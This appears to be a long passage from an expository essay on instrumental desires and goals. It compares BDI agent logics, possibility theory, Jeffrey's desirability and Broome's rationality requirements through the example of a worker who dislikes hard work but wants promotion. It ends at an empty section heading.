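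*A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) has a similar rule for intentions. An agent may intend something only if the agent desires it, thinks it possible and doesn't believe it has already come about. Under this rule, the worker could intend to work hard only if "desire" is used in its broad sense.

In *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, Leask denies that goals must be a subset of desires. Desires may be too abstract to act on, and goals can be more concrete approximations of them. For example, a worker who desires a successful career might adopt the goal of promotion. This doesn't cover the worker's other goal of working hard, though, since hard work isn't a more concrete version of promotion.

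### When a needed resource inherits the desire

In *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*, Wassel and Thomason let desire pass to some means at full strength. They represent desires as default rules with priorities, much as in Thomason's earlier logic, and add a rule that derives new desires from existing ones. By this rule, if an agent desires to do something that requires a resource, it also desires to have the resource, under the same conditions and with the same priority.

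Their example is a traveller who unpacks in a hotel and finds no toothpaste. The traveller has a standing desire to brush their teeth at bedtime. Brushing requires toothpaste, so the traveller also desires to have toothpaste. They can't plan how to get any, because they don't know where to find a drugstore and have no time to look. The traveller is left with a further desire, to know where a drugstore is. Later, on the way to an appointment, the traveller passes one, which satisfies that desire and revives the plan.

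This is some evidence for purely instrumental desires. Wassel and Thomason point out that an ordinary BDI agent adopts an intention only when it has a complete plan. The traveller doesn't have one, so something other than an intention must explain why the traveller notices the drugstore. David Chan, who wanted intentions to replace instrumental desires, could answer that the traveller has a conditional intention to buy toothpaste if a chance comes up, but this would mean giving up the requirement of a complete plan.

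The rule covers resources such as tools, money and fuel, and it starts from a desire to perform an action. To apply it to the worker, we have to treat promotion as an action the worker performs and effort as a resource that action uses up, like fuel. The worker would then desire to work hard, with the same priority as the desire for promotion. This derived desire would override the dislike of work if the dislike had a lower priority. Priorities only rank desires and are never added together, so the new desire doesn't count the motive for promotion twice.

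Equal priority makes sense for toothpaste, because the traveller can't brush without it, but it makes less sense for something that only improves the agent's chances. The traveller presumably finds nothing attractive about toothpaste, so desire passes along the chain only in the broad sense. The worker could have such a desire while disliking every evening at the office.

Wassel and Thomason also describe a goal that their method can't produce. A dieter who is equally drawn to cheesecake and to the diet might sensibly settle for a low-calorie dessert. The dieter had no desire for that dessert, and it isn't a means to either the cheesecake or the diet. Default rules let one desire defeat another but don't produce compromises. A worker who compromised by staying late twice a week would pose the same difficulty.

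### Intending a means that one dislikes

*A logical model of Theory of Mind for virtual agents* has separate conditions for desiring a means and for intending it. Desires have degrees from −1 to 1, with negative degrees for aversions. The agent comes to desire a means, to the same degree as the end, if it strongly believes that the means leads to the end and sees no clash with any other desire or aversion, however weak. To intend the means, the agent must have the end as a goal, strongly believe that the means leads to it and think the means possible. A clash prevents the intention only if the opposing desire is stronger than the desire for the end.

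The model checks means for clashes but still allows the reluctant worker, as long as the worker's reluctance is weaker than their ambition. Suppose the worker desires promotion to degree 0.9 and free evenings to degree 0.6, and believes to degree 0.8 that hard work leads to promotion, which is above the model's threshold of 0.75 for a strong belief. Hard work would use up the evenings, so the worker doesn't come to desire it. The worker still intends it, because the desire for free evenings is weaker than the desire for promotion. If the desire for free evenings were 0.95, the worker wouldn't intend to work hard.

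The model's own example involves a stronger conflict. Mary's desire to talk about her holidays has degree 0.77. She could tell her friend John that she is going to her home town to see her father, or just that she is going there. John's father died recently, and Mary, who likes John, has adopted his wish to avoid the subject. This wish outweighs her desire to talk about her holidays, so she doesn't mention her father.

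The comparison considers each desire separately, so if the worker also desired exercise and time with friends, each to degree 0.6, all three desires together would do no more to prevent the intention than one of them alone. The model does not make this comparison for later steps. Once an agent intends something, it also intends any means that it strongly believes would lead to it. A worker who intends to work all weekend, and strongly believes that missing a sister's wedding would make this possible, would therefore intend to miss the wedding, however much they desired to go.

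### Desire measured by the worst case

Dubois, Lorini and Prade, in *A possibility theory-based approach to desire change*, separate desires from goals more thoroughly by giving them different logics. They take desiring something to mean finding it satisfactory or enjoyable, which is close to the narrow sense. For example, a person with a taste for sushi may intend to eat some today, then drop that intention after learning that the fish might not be fresh, while still having a taste for sushi.

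They measure desire by giving each possible world w a degree of desirability, δ(w), between 0 and 1. The strength of a desire for φ is the desirability of the worst world in which φ is true:

Δ(φ) = the minimum of δ(w) over all worlds w in which φ is true

Da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi used the same minimum, Δ, to keep the pain of dental treatment out of a patient's goals. Possibility theorists call Δ a "guaranteed possibility" measure because the agent gets at least Δ(φ) satisfaction no matter how φ comes about.

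It may seem odd to measure a desire by its worst case, but the minimum follows from two assumptions about how an agent compares prospects. One is a convention that nothing is more desirable than an impossible state, since no one can be disappointed by it. The other is that adding the same alternative to two prospects doesn't reverse their order. If tea is at least as desirable as coffee, then "tea or juice" is at least as desirable as "coffee or juice". The argument then has three steps:

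1. An impossible state is at least as desirable as tea. Adding coffee to both sides, coffee is at least as desirable as "coffee or tea".
2. Suppose that tea is at least as desirable as coffee. Adding coffee to both sides, "coffee or tea" is at least as desirable as "coffee or coffee", which is just coffee.
3. So "coffee or tea" is exactly as desirable as coffee, the less desirable of the two.

Dubois and colleagues prove that, given these assumptions and a few routine ones, any scale from 0 to 1 that agrees with the agent's comparisons must take the minimum.

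For the worker, there are four worlds to consider.

| World | Desirability, δ |
|---|---|
| Promotion without hard work | 1 |
| Promotion with hard work | 0.6 |
| Neither promotion nor hard work | 0.3 |
| Hard work without promotion | 0 |

The strengths of the worker's desires follow directly:

- Δ(promotion) = min(1, 0.6) = 0.6
- Δ(work) = min(0.6, 0) = 0
- Δ(no work) = min(1, 0.3) = 0.3

In the narrow sense of "desire", the worker desires promotion, has a weaker desire not to work hard, and has no desire to work hard. This description needs no special rule for means.

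The worker also desires promotion and hard work together, to degree 0.6, because the only world containing both has that desirability. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that has two things together as a goal also has each as a goal. In this system, by contrast, an agent that desires either of two things also desires both together, but it can desire both together without desiring each.

If Paul likes cheese and likes wine, it is plausible that he must like the two together at least as much as either alone, but not if the wine is corked. Dubois, Lorini and Prade's *Nonmonotonic desires* is a first attempt to model pairs of things that please less together than separately.

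The measure also cannot represent mixed feelings. Dubois and colleagues require at least one world to have a desirability of 0, since an agent that desired everything would have no use for desires. That world either contains hard work or doesn't, so either Δ(work) or Δ(no work) must be 0. A worker who partly enjoyed both the projects and the free evenings could not desire both work and no work, although many people would describe their jobs this way.

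### The best world that remains

None of this yet determines what the worker will do. Dubois and colleagues hold that whether a world is possible in reality should affect which goals the agent adopts, but not how its desires change. They don't give a rule for adopting goals, so this illustration uses a simple one: the agent aims for the most desirable world consistent with its beliefs.

The worker believes that promotion requires hard work, which excludes the world with promotion and no hard work, whose desirability is 1. The best remaining world is the one with both, at 0.6. The worker aims for it and so pursues hard work, though Δ(work) is still 0. If the worker valued free evenings more, so that the world with neither had a desirability of 0.7, the worker would follow the same rule but aim for that world and not pursue hard work.

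Under this rule, an agent can pursue something it doesn't desire. That goes further than Dubois and colleagues, who distinguish goals from desires but still describe goals as "desires that have been actualized by the agent", so hard work wouldn't be a goal in their vocabulary. *Bipolar Possibility Theory as a Basis for a Logic of Desire* defines a "realistic desire" as one whose object is both satisfying and, as far as the agent believes, possible. Hard work wouldn't be a realistic desire either, because it is possible but not satisfying.

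The illustrative rule has two weaknesses. It selects a whole world, including the fatigue, so it doesn't distinguish means from side effects. It also depends only on the best world still open, so the risk of working all winter for nothing doesn't affect the choice.

### Lorini's definition and its limit

Lorini (2021), in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*, does without numbers. Each agent has two separate rankings of the worlds it envisages, one by plausibility and one by desirability. The agent *knows* whatever is true in all the worlds it envisages and *believes* whatever is true in the most plausible of them. It desires φ if φ is false in all the least desirable worlds it envisages. In symbols, with W⁻ for the set of those least desirable worlds:

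D(φ) holds if and only if no world in W⁻ makes φ true

If the worker envisages all four worlds in the table, the least desirable is hard work without promotion. The worker therefore desires promotion, doesn't desire hard work and desires not to work hard, as before. Lorini also defines a "strong desire": an agent strongly desires φ if every world with φ is more desirable than every world without it. The worker strongly desires promotion, since 1 and 0.6 are both higher than 0.3 and 0. The desire not to work hard isn't strong, because promotion with hard work is more desirable than neither.

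One of Lorini's definitions comes close to a direct test of whether desire spreads. Under this definition, starting to desire ψ would make an agent desire φ exactly when φ is false in all the least desirable worlds without ψ. If ψ is promotion and φ is hard work, there are two worlds without ψ: one with neither, which has a desirability of 0.3, and one with hard work but no promotion, which has a desirability of 0. The less desirable world contains hard work, so a new desire for promotion would not bring a desire for hard work.

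The answer depends on whether the worker would rather work without pay or have neither work nor pay. An employee who enjoyed the work would rather do it for nothing than not do it, so the test gives the opposite result for that employee. The example is close to Chappell's case of a prisoner who would find no comfort in a hacksaw that didn't get him out.

Lorini separates preference from desire. A "realistic" preference compares only the most plausible worlds. Suppose there are three of these, and none includes promotion without hard work. An optimist compares the best cases, which are 0.6 for working hard and 0.3 for not, and prefers to work hard. A pessimist compares the worst cases, which are 0 for working hard and 0.3 for not, and prefers not to. The optimist prefers working hard without desiring it, which is a formal version of favouring something in the broad sense but not the narrow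 one.

In Lorini's own example, two robots or self-driving vehicles meet at a crossroads. Each can stop or continue. A vehicle that stops loses time, but if both continue, they collide and both lose time. Each strongly desires to avoid a collision and not to lose time. A vehicle that stops to let the other pass is in the worker's position, since it accepts an undesired delay to avoid something worse.

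The definition of desire fails, however, for a worker who *knows* that promotion and hard work always go together:

1. Every world that the worker envisages contains both or neither.
2. The envisaged worlds with promotion are therefore exactly the ones with hard work.
3. Whether an agent desires something depends only on which envisaged worlds contain it.
4. The worker therefore desires both promotion and hard work, or neither.

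In the example, only the worlds at 0.6 and 0.3 remain. The worse one contains neither promotion nor hard work, so the worker now desires hard work as well as promotion, and no longer desires *not* to work hard. Gaining this knowledge seems to have removed the reluctance, but an employee who discovers that hard work is the only route to promotion doesn't begin to like the late evenings.

Merely believing that the two go together doesn't produce this result. A worker with that belief still envisages worlds where one occurs without the other, though as less plausible, and the definition of desire covers those worlds too. The worker's dislike of hard work therefore shows up only as long as the worker can envisage such worlds.

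The definition of desire in *Hidden Uncertainty in the Logical Representation of Desires* (Lang et al., 2003) runs into the problem sooner because it uses only the most normal worlds. Roughly, a person desires something if the best of the most normal worlds with it are preferable to the most normal worlds without it. If hard work normally brings promotion and idleness normally doesn't, the worker compares 0.6 with 0.3, and so desires to work hard. This is a reasonable account of desire in the broad sense, but it can't represent the worker's reluctance.

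### Weighing the chances

Expected utility weights the value of each outcome by its probability, which shows how much risk is worth taking in a way that the best or worst case alone cannot. Suppose promotion has a utility of 100 for the worker and hard work has a utility of -30. The chance of promotion is 0.6 with hard work and 0.1 without it.

| Choice | If promoted | If not promoted | Expected utility |
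|---|---|---|---|
| Work hard | 100 − 30 = 70 | −30 | 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × (−30) = 30 |
| Don't work hard | 100 | 0 | 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 |

Working hard scores 30 and not working scores 10, so the worker should work hard. If p is the chance of promotion with hard work and q the chance without it, hard work scores higher when 100p − 30 is greater than 100q, that is, when p − q is greater than 0.3, and here it is 0.5.

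In this calculation, the worker still dislikes hard work. It is worth −30 in itself and +50 through its effect on the chance of promotion, a net gain of 20. The −30 represents the worker's attitude to work in the narrow sense, while the +50 represents the work's usefulness, which comes entirely from the value of promotion.

The second figure also shows that the strength of a derived desire for a means should depend on how much the means raises the chance of achieving the end. Multiplying the desire for the end by the chance of success is a natural way to calculate that strength, but it ignores the chance of success without the means. At a generous firm where the chance of promotion is 0.6 with hard work and 0.5 without it, working hard still scores 30, but not working scores 50. Hard work is as likely to end in promotion as before, but its usefulness has fallen from 50 to 10, which is too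 little to justify the effort.

By contrast, a fixed threshold for strong belief, as in the job-interview model, can make an agent too cautious. With the threshold at 75 per cent, a worker who thinks hard work has a 60 per cent chance of leading to promotion would never form the intention, even if the promotion were worth ten times as much.

One could argue that the worker should go home anyway, because not working hard is better whether or not the promotion comes. The worker who goes home gets 100 rather than 70 if it comes, and 0 rather than −30 if it doesn't.

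Boella and colleagues quote the same argument about nuclear weapons. If there is no war, arms are a waste of money, and if there is a war, everyone will die with or without them, so a country should disarm and save the money. As they note, this conclusion follows only if arming has no effect on whether there is a war. Likewise, the argument for going home would be sound if hard work made no difference to the chance of promotion, but the purpose of the work is to raise that chance.

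Some BDI theorists have used expected value to choose an agent's intentions. *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (2013) describes Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who is sure of keeping his seat and wonders whether to run for the Senate. He first has to decide whether to hold an opinion poll, which might show that most voters approve of the move. He believes he could retire, but retiring isn't in any of his goal worlds, so it plays no part in his choice. The expected value of each course that is among his goals determines what he intends. A poll that improved the decision enough could be worth holding even if Phil had no interest in polls.

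### Jeffrey's desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), extended this kind of calculation from actions to anything that might be true. The desirability of φ is the average utility of the worlds in which φ is true, weighted by how probable each would be if φ were true:

Des(φ) = Σ P(w | φ) × u(w)

Here u(w) is the utility of world w and P(w | φ) is its probability given φ. One can think of the score as how welcome it would be to learn that φ is true.

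With the figures above, Des(work) is 30 and Des(no work) is 10. The score for promotion depends on how likely the worker is to have worked for it. The chance of promotion is 0.3 with hard work and 0.05 without it. If working and not working are equally likely beforehand, six promotions out of seven follow hard work, so Des(promotion) = (6 × 70 + 1 × 100) ÷ 7, or about 74.

Before learning anything, the worker has an average prospect of 20, halfway between 30 and 10. Learning that they will work hard would therefore be good news despite the late evenings, because it would make promotion more likely. So the worker desires hard work in Jeffrey's sense, which is the broad sense of desire.

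Things can also score highly without being useful. If the worker gets tired in exactly the worlds where they work hard, Des(fatigue) is also 30, although fatigue does not help bring about promotion. Eating in the directors' dining room would score well too, since only senior staff eat there. An agent that used desirability to choose its goals would therefore need separate information about causes, just as Thomason's planning logic did.

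If the worker is certain that promotion and hard work go together, the two scores become equal. Only two worlds then have any probability. One contains both and is worth 100 − 30 = 70, and the other contains neither and is worth 0. The first is the only one with promotion and the only one with hard work, so Des(promotion) = Des(work) = 70. The worker's desirabilities no longer distinguish the attraction from the drawback.

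This is the same limit as Lorini's, expressed in numbers. Both definitions evaluate whole worlds, so they give the same evaluation to any two things that occur in all the same worlds. In Jeffrey's theory, however, only the scores are equal. The underlying utilities still differ, because promotion without hard work would be worth 100 even to a worker who gave it no chance of happening.

These utilities suggest a better test for desire in the narrow sense, which is to hold promotion fixed and vary hard work. Adding hard work lowers the value from 100 to 70 with promotion and from 0 to −30 without it. The degrees of desirability in the earlier example also fall, from 1 to 0.6 and from 0.3 to 0. Hard work makes things worse either way, so the worker is averse to it, whatever the worker believes about how to get promoted.

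The test won't always give a single answer. Suppose the worker would be ashamed of an unearned promotion and values it at only 50. With a promotion, hard work now raises the value from 50 to 70, but without one it still lowers the value from 0 to −30. This worker desires an earned promotion rather than hard work in general, and hard work is part of that end as well as a means to it.

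## How an instrumental goal is kept, revised and dropped

A worker who dislikes hard work may still keep at it for a whole winter. Since the work doesn't appeal to them, something else must explain why they continue. Philosophers have usually looked for the explanation in what rationality requires of anyone who has an end.

### Willing the end and taking the means

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it and within their power, so far as reason has a decisive influence on their actions. This principle applies to the worker whether or not they like working hard, because they are able to do it and can't get the promotion otherwise.

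The philosopher John Broome has given a more exact version. Rationality requires a person to intend a means if three conditions hold at the same time:

1. The person intends the end.
2. The person believes that without the means, the end would not come about.
3. The person believes that the means will not come about unless they now intend it.

The last condition excludes things that will happen anyway. If the firm promotes only people who are at least thirty, and the worker turns thirty in March, the worker doesn't have to intend to turn thirty.

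Such a requirement has two readings. Write E for intending the end, B for the beliefs in conditions 2 and 3, M for intending the means, and R for "rationality requires that". The "narrow-scope" reading is (E ∧ B) → R(M), so rationality requires anyone who intends the end and has the beliefs to intend the means. The "wide-scope" reading, which Broome favours, is R((E ∧ B) → M), so rationality requires only that a person not intend the end and have the beliefs while failing to intend the means.

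The difference between the narrow and wide readings matters when the end is bad. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* gives the example of someone who wants to poison a wealthy aunt for her money and could do it only with cyanide. On the narrow reading, this person ought to give her cyanide just because they want to kill her. The wide reading doesn't imply this, because the person can also meet the requirement by giving up the plan to kill her.

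Whether a person's attitudes are coherent is a separate question from whether there is any reason to have them, a distinction that frames the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*. If a promotion is worth having, the reasons for it are also reasons to work hard. A worker who would be miserable in the senior post may have no good reason to work for it, but is still incoherent if they intend to get it without intending to do the work. Broome's *Are intentions reasons?* (2001) holds that intending an end requires a person to intend the means they believe necessary, but that the intention gives them no reason to take those means if the end isn't worth pursuing.

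The main objection to the wide-scope reading is that it treats all ways of complying alike, a feature the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* calls "symmetry". An incoherent agent can comply by intending the means, dropping the end or abandoning the belief that connects them, but these don't seem equally rational. Suppose the worker can't face the late evenings and so decides that promotion doesn't take hard work after all. The worker now complies, but only through wishful thinking.

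A defender can reply that this worker breaks a different rule, which requires beliefs to follow the evidence. That reply works for beliefs, but the two intentions also seem asymmetric. People normally reason from an end to its means, and it would be odd to give up on a promotion merely because one hadn't yet formed an intention to work for it. The defender can answer that the requirement only identifies incoherent combinations of attitudes and leaves open how people should resolve them. Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that three serious objections to the approach all depend on one assumption about the reasons behind the requirement, and that defenders can reject this assumption.

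The wide-scope reading fits the reluctant worker fairly well. That the evenings are unpleasant is a good reason to reconsider the promotion, so dropping that end is often sensible. But their unpleasantness is not evidence about how the firm promotes people.

### The worker who never starts

Suppose a worker resolves in October to get promoted and is sure that this takes hard work, but goes home at five every day until spring. If the worker never intended to work hard, they clearly violated Broome's requirement.

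The philosopher R. Jay Wallace traced this kind of failure to inconsistent beliefs. The worker believes that promotion is possible, that it is possible only if they intend to work hard, and that they don't intend to. These beliefs can't all be true. But people can be wrong about their own intentions. A worker may have told everyone about the plan and sincerely think they intend to carry it out, yet have made no real commitment to it. That worker has consistent beliefs but still fails to take the means to their end.

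Procrastination is harder to classify because the failure appears only over time. Many people who never start intend each evening to start tomorrow. A worker who does this all winter intends both the promotion and the hard work it requires throughout, so their intentions are coherent at every moment.

For such cases, Broome adds that an agent must act on an intention unless they deliberately repudiate it. A worker who meant to stay late tonight, hasn't changed their mind, and simply leaves at five violates this requirement. But Broome allows people to repudiate an intention for no reason, so a worker who deliberately cancels tonight's work every evening and decides to begin tomorrow instead complies every time.

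That worker's mistake is probably believing that tomorrow's session will happen, when by February there is plenty of evidence that it will be cancelled too. A worker who took this evidence seriously would have to conclude that the promotion isn't coming, and then either stop cancelling or give up the promotion as an end.

Broome also applies the requirement to choices between values that have no common measure. Suppose a career and free time are two such values, and no reason makes either the right choice. Without some commitment, the worker might stay late on Monday for the career, turn down a project on Tuesday for free time, and end the winter with little of either. Once the worker has chosen promotion, they must stick to it until they decide otherwise, even though it was no better than the alternative.

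### Goals relative to a reason

So far the worker has kept both the end and the belief. An account of instrumental goals must also cover what happens when one of these goes. Cohen and Levesque, who defined an intention as a kind of persistent goal, provided for this with a "relativised" version. An agent has p as a persistent goal relative to q if:

1. the agent has the goal that p come about later;
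2. the agent believes that p is not yet true; and
3. the agent will not drop the goal before coming to believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

Here q is the agent's reason for having the goal. Without the clause about q, the agent would be what Cohen and Levesque call "fanatical" and would keep working hard whatever happened to the promotion.

In the worker's case, p is "I have worked hard until the spring" and q is "I have the goal of promotion, and promotion requires hard work". The worker should then drop the goal of working hard on making any of several discoveries.

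| What the worker learns | Why the goal should end |
|---|---|
| Spring has arrived and the last project is finished | Success |
| An illness has made long hours impossible | Impossibility |
| The senior post involves constant travel, and the worker no longer wants it | Loss of the end |
| The firm promotes strictly by seniority | Loss of the means-end belief |
| A two-week course would lead to the same promotion | A better means |

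An unexpected promotion in January also belongs with loss of the end, because people stop pursuing what they already have.

Finding a better means is a harder case than the others. If q includes the belief that promotion requires hard work, the existence of the course makes q false. But if the worker believed only that hard work would bring promotion, q can still be true. q could also include the condition that the worker knows of no better means, but then any slight improvement would be grounds for dropping the goal, and intentions are supposed to resist casual reconsideration. It would be more sensible to require an improvement large enough to justify the effort of making a new plan.

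The definition also doesn't require an agent to drop a goal when the reason for it fails. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent can't have a goal that its beliefs rule out, so it must drop the goal if it comes to believe that p is true or impossible. If it comes to believe that q is false, it may drop the goal but doesn't have to. A worker who learned that the firm promotes by seniority and kept staying late would still satisfy all three clauses. For hard work to be a purely instrumental goal, the definition must add that the agent drops the goal once the reason fails. People don't always do this, and they sometimes keep pursuing a means after its end is gone.

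When each goal is held relative to the one it serves, a change to the final goal affects the whole plan. Suppose a worker hires a babysitter in order to work hard, and works hard in order to get promoted. If the worker no longer wants the promotion, they should drop the goal of working hard and cancel the babysitter.

### The agent that couldn't buy soda

Programmers have struggled to get this dependence right. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, describe an agent that wants to quench its thirst and therefore adopts the goal of buying a can of soda. At the shop, it finds that the soda has sold out but bottled water is available. It should buy the water, but agents written in existing languages may not.

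In AgentSpeak, a widely cited BDI programming language, an agent can drop an entire intention as soon as it can't take the next step. The thirsty agent might therefore give up on quenching its thirst because there is no soda, which shows too little commitment to the end. In two other languages, CAN and its successor CANPLAN, an agent keeps a goal until it achieves the goal or meets a failure condition that the programmer has specified. This can make the agent too committed to the means, so that it waits in the shop indefinitely for a delivery.

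In CANPLAN, a goal has the form Goal(φs, P, φf), where φs is the success condition, P is a program for achieving it, and φf is the failure condition. If P gets stuck before φs is true, the agent restarts the goal. Since it can always restart the soda goal, that goal never counts as stuck, and the agent never looks for another way to achieve the goal it serves.

Sardina and Padgham's revised language, CANPLAN2, changes this rule. The agent restarts a goal only if it has a plan for that goal that it can act on now. If it has no such plan for getting soda, the soda goal counts as stuck, and the agent looks for another way to quench its thirst. Since water is available, it drops the soda goal and buys water. If there were no water either, it would keep the soda goal and wait. Sardina and Padgham also prove that the agent looks for alternatives from the bottom up, so it would try a usable plan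 for getting soda elsewhere before switching to water.

They then prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a goal only in these circumstances:

- It believes it has achieved the goal, or that the failure condition is true.
- It believes one of these things about a higher goal that the goal serves.
- The goal is stuck, and the agent can act on another plan for a higher goal.
- The goal is part of an advance plan for a higher goal, and the agent finds that this plan has no solution.

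This list covers only some of the discoveries that should make the worker stop. It leaves out finding a better means, unless the present one is stuck. A worker who followed CANPLAN2's rules and heard about the two-week course would keep working late as long as there were projects to do. The list also leaves out losing the means-end belief. The agent checks whether a plan suits the circumstances when it selects the plan, but not while carrying it out. A worker who learned of the seniority rule would therefore keep working late, unless the programmer had made "the firm promotes by seniority" a failure condition.

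Whether an agent drops a goal when it no longer has the end that the goal served also depends on the goal's failure condition. CANPLAN2 has rules for adopting top-level goals, such as one that makes an idle robot consider cleaning a dirty room, but these rules don't cover when to drop a goal. The robot gives up cleaning when other work arrives because the programmer listed other work as a failure condition.

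Sardina and Padgham call their agents "flexible single-minded". A single-minded agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, while an open-minded agent also drops a goal when the motivation for it is no longer valid. CANPLAN2 falls between the two. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that the restart rule assumes there is good reason to expect a plan to succeed when it suits the circumstances. If that assumption is false, an agent can keep repeating a plan that it can always carry out but that never works.

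### The beliefs that support a goal

CANPLAN2's failure condition combines many different reasons for giving up a goal. In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) separate these reasons by tracing how a desire becomes an intention. Their guiding principle is that an agent can't activate, keep, choose or pursue any goal without relevant beliefs to support it. They had stated this principle in a talk with the same title (Paglieri and Castelfranchi 2006), where they also distinguished four stages.

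| Stage | Type of goal that results | Beliefs that support it | Beliefs that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Active | Something has triggered the goal, or its condition holds | |
| Evaluation | Pursuable | | It is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible |
| Deliberation | Chosen | It is valuable or urgent | It costs too much or is incompatible with another goal |
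| Checking | Executive, meaning ready for action | Some action is a means to it | The agent lacks the ability, or the circumstances are wrong |

Each type of goal includes the conditions for the types before it, so a change of belief that removes a goal from one type also removes it from all later types, but not from earlier ones. Suppose the worker learns that the firm promotes everyone after five years. The worker desires the promotion as much as before, but it is no longer something to pursue because it will happen anyway. If the worker instead decides that the promotion isn't worth the late evenings, they could still pursue it but don't choose to. If the babysitter falls ill, the worker can't stay late tonight but still intends to work hard this winter.

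Paglieri and Castelfranchi also distinguish three kinds of incompatibility. Two goals may be impossible to achieve in the same world, they may compete for the same resources, or they may both be only means to the same end, which makes one of them superfluous. Promotion and free evenings compete for the worker's time. Hard work and the two-week course are both means to promotion, so a worker who learns of the course has a reason to drop one of them. CANPLAN2 makes no provision for dropping a goal when the agent finds a better means.

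In this model, an intention is made of goals and beliefs. An agent has an intention for the future when it has chosen an end and an action, and believes that the action is a means to the end. Paglieri and Castelfranchi compare such an intention to a molecule, in contrast to Bratman's view that intentions are as basic as beliefs and desires. If the worker stops believing that hard work leads to promotion, the intention to work hard is lost at once. Promotion is still a chosen goal, so the worker has a reason to look for another means.

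It is less clear what happens to the goal of working hard. By the definition of an intention, the worker has chosen this action as well as the end, and losing the means-end belief doesn't by itself cancel that choice. The worker has to drop the goal under the general principle instead, because its only support was the belief that it would bring promotion. Paglieri and Castelfranchi also equate active goals with desires, which fits the goal of working hard only in the broad sense of "desire".

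The resistance of intentions to reconsideration is harder to explain on the molecular view. Paglieri and Castelfranchi claim that the view can account for this inertia, but list it among the problems they have yet to work out. If an intention is defined in terms of current goals and beliefs, it is not obvious what keeps the worker from reopening the question every time a belief about the drawbacks changes slightly. They also leave open whether the stages have a fixed order. People sometimes work out a plan before deciding whether to pursue the goal, as the worker might do to find out how many evenings a promotion would take up.

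### When the belief is false

A false means-end belief supports an instrumental goal as well as a true one does. Suppose the firm promotes strictly by seniority and the worker doesn't know. The worker who stays late is still coherent, because Broome's requirement refers only to what a person believes. But the late evenings serve nothing the worker wants, and the mistake is the only reason to work them.

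The worker won't discover the error by succeeding at the work. They can finish every project on time and feel that the plan is going well. If they are promoted in the spring because of seniority, they will probably credit the late evenings and recommend them to others.

In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model, the agent acts, gets feedback, then revises its beliefs and looks for faults in its plan. The worker gets feedback about the work every week but about the promotion only once. The worker would learn more by finding out who has been promoted and how late they stayed.

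The opposite error is to miss a means that exists. Boella and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to adopt a desire as a goal because it wrongly believes the desire is beyond its ability to achieve. A worker who wrongly thinks the firm promotes by seniority will go home at five and may never discover the mistake. This error can be harder to correct, because someone who tries and fails learns something from the failure.

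### The politician's choice of beliefs

Boella and colleagues use this difference to argue that goals may sometimes help determine what an agent believes. The politician in their example believes that higher public spending would reduce unemployment and so win him re-election. At first he also believes that a liberal policy would reduce unemployment. Someone he trusts then convinces him that a liberal policy won't win him re-election. He must now give up either his belief in the liberal policy or his belief that lower unemployment wins elections, and by assumption the evidence favours neither. He would like the liberal policy to work because he is attached to his liberal view of the economy, but Boella and colleagues say that keeping his belief in the policy for that reason would be wishful thinking.

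They recommend comparing what would happen in each case.

| | Lower unemployment does win elections | Lower unemployment doesn't win elections |
|---|---|---|
| He keeps the belief that it does | He raises spending and can win | He raises spending and loses |
| He gives up that belief | He does nothing and loses | He does nothing and loses |

If he cares only about re-election, he can't do worse by keeping the belief, and he may do better. He should therefore give up his faith in the liberal policy.

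The distinction depends on whether a belief leads the agent to act. Suppose a worker hopes that a senior post is vacant. Believing that it is vacant does not make it so, so the hope is no reason for the belief. But if the worker also wants to apply for the post if it is vacant, the belief is useful, because the worker will apply only if they believe there is a vacancy. In Boella and colleagues' terms, wishful thinking maximises the goals that an agent would have achieved if its beliefs were true, whereas a rational choice of beliefs maximises the goals that it could achieve.

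They try to express this in formal rules, with awkward results. One rule, which they name "Wishful Thinking", selects the belief set with the best possible outcome. In the example, this is the belief that lower unemployment wins elections, which they had just defended as rational. A cautious rule, which compares worst outcomes, selects the opposite belief. A neutral rule, which compares every outcome of one choice with every outcome of the other, gives a tie.

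These last two results don't follow from the paper's definitions, which rank outcomes by what the agent achieves. The worst outcome of either belief is that the politician achieves nothing. The cautious rule should therefore give a tie, and the neutral rule should favour keeping the belief. The calculation seems to count trying and failing as worse than not trying, which would be reasonable if trying had a downside, but in this version of the example it has none.

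They then suppose that the politician would rather not raise spending. If he gives up the belief about elections, he is sure to avoid higher spending. If he keeps it, he may win re-election, but he may also raise spending and still lose. Keeping the belief is therefore no longer at least as good as giving it up in every case. The cautious rule now really does favour giving it up, and the neutral rule gives a tie, even though he cares more about re-election than about spending.

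The reluctant worker is in this more difficult position. Believing that hard work brings promotion keeps promotion possible, but the worker may lose a winter of evenings. The decision must depend on how likely the belief is to be true. With the utilities used earlier, and no chance of promotion without hard work, the worker should try if hard work has more than a 30 per cent chance of success.

A worker who reasons like this can think the chance is even and stay late anyway, without having to decide what to believe. Boella and colleagues exclude this option by assuming that the agent must choose one set of beliefs, a simplification they defend as a way for an agent with limited time to decide quickly. But for an agent that can reason with probabilities, the argument shows that an uncertain means may be worth taking, not that the agent should believe it will work.

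Boella and colleagues compare their proposal with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's idea of "conventional wisdom". Galbraith wrote that people associate truth with convenience, including whatever promises to spare them awkward effort. The comparison fits the worker poorly, because the convenient belief is that hard work gets nobody promoted. That belief would spare the worker the effort but also rule out the promotion.

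### Limits on how an agent pursues a means

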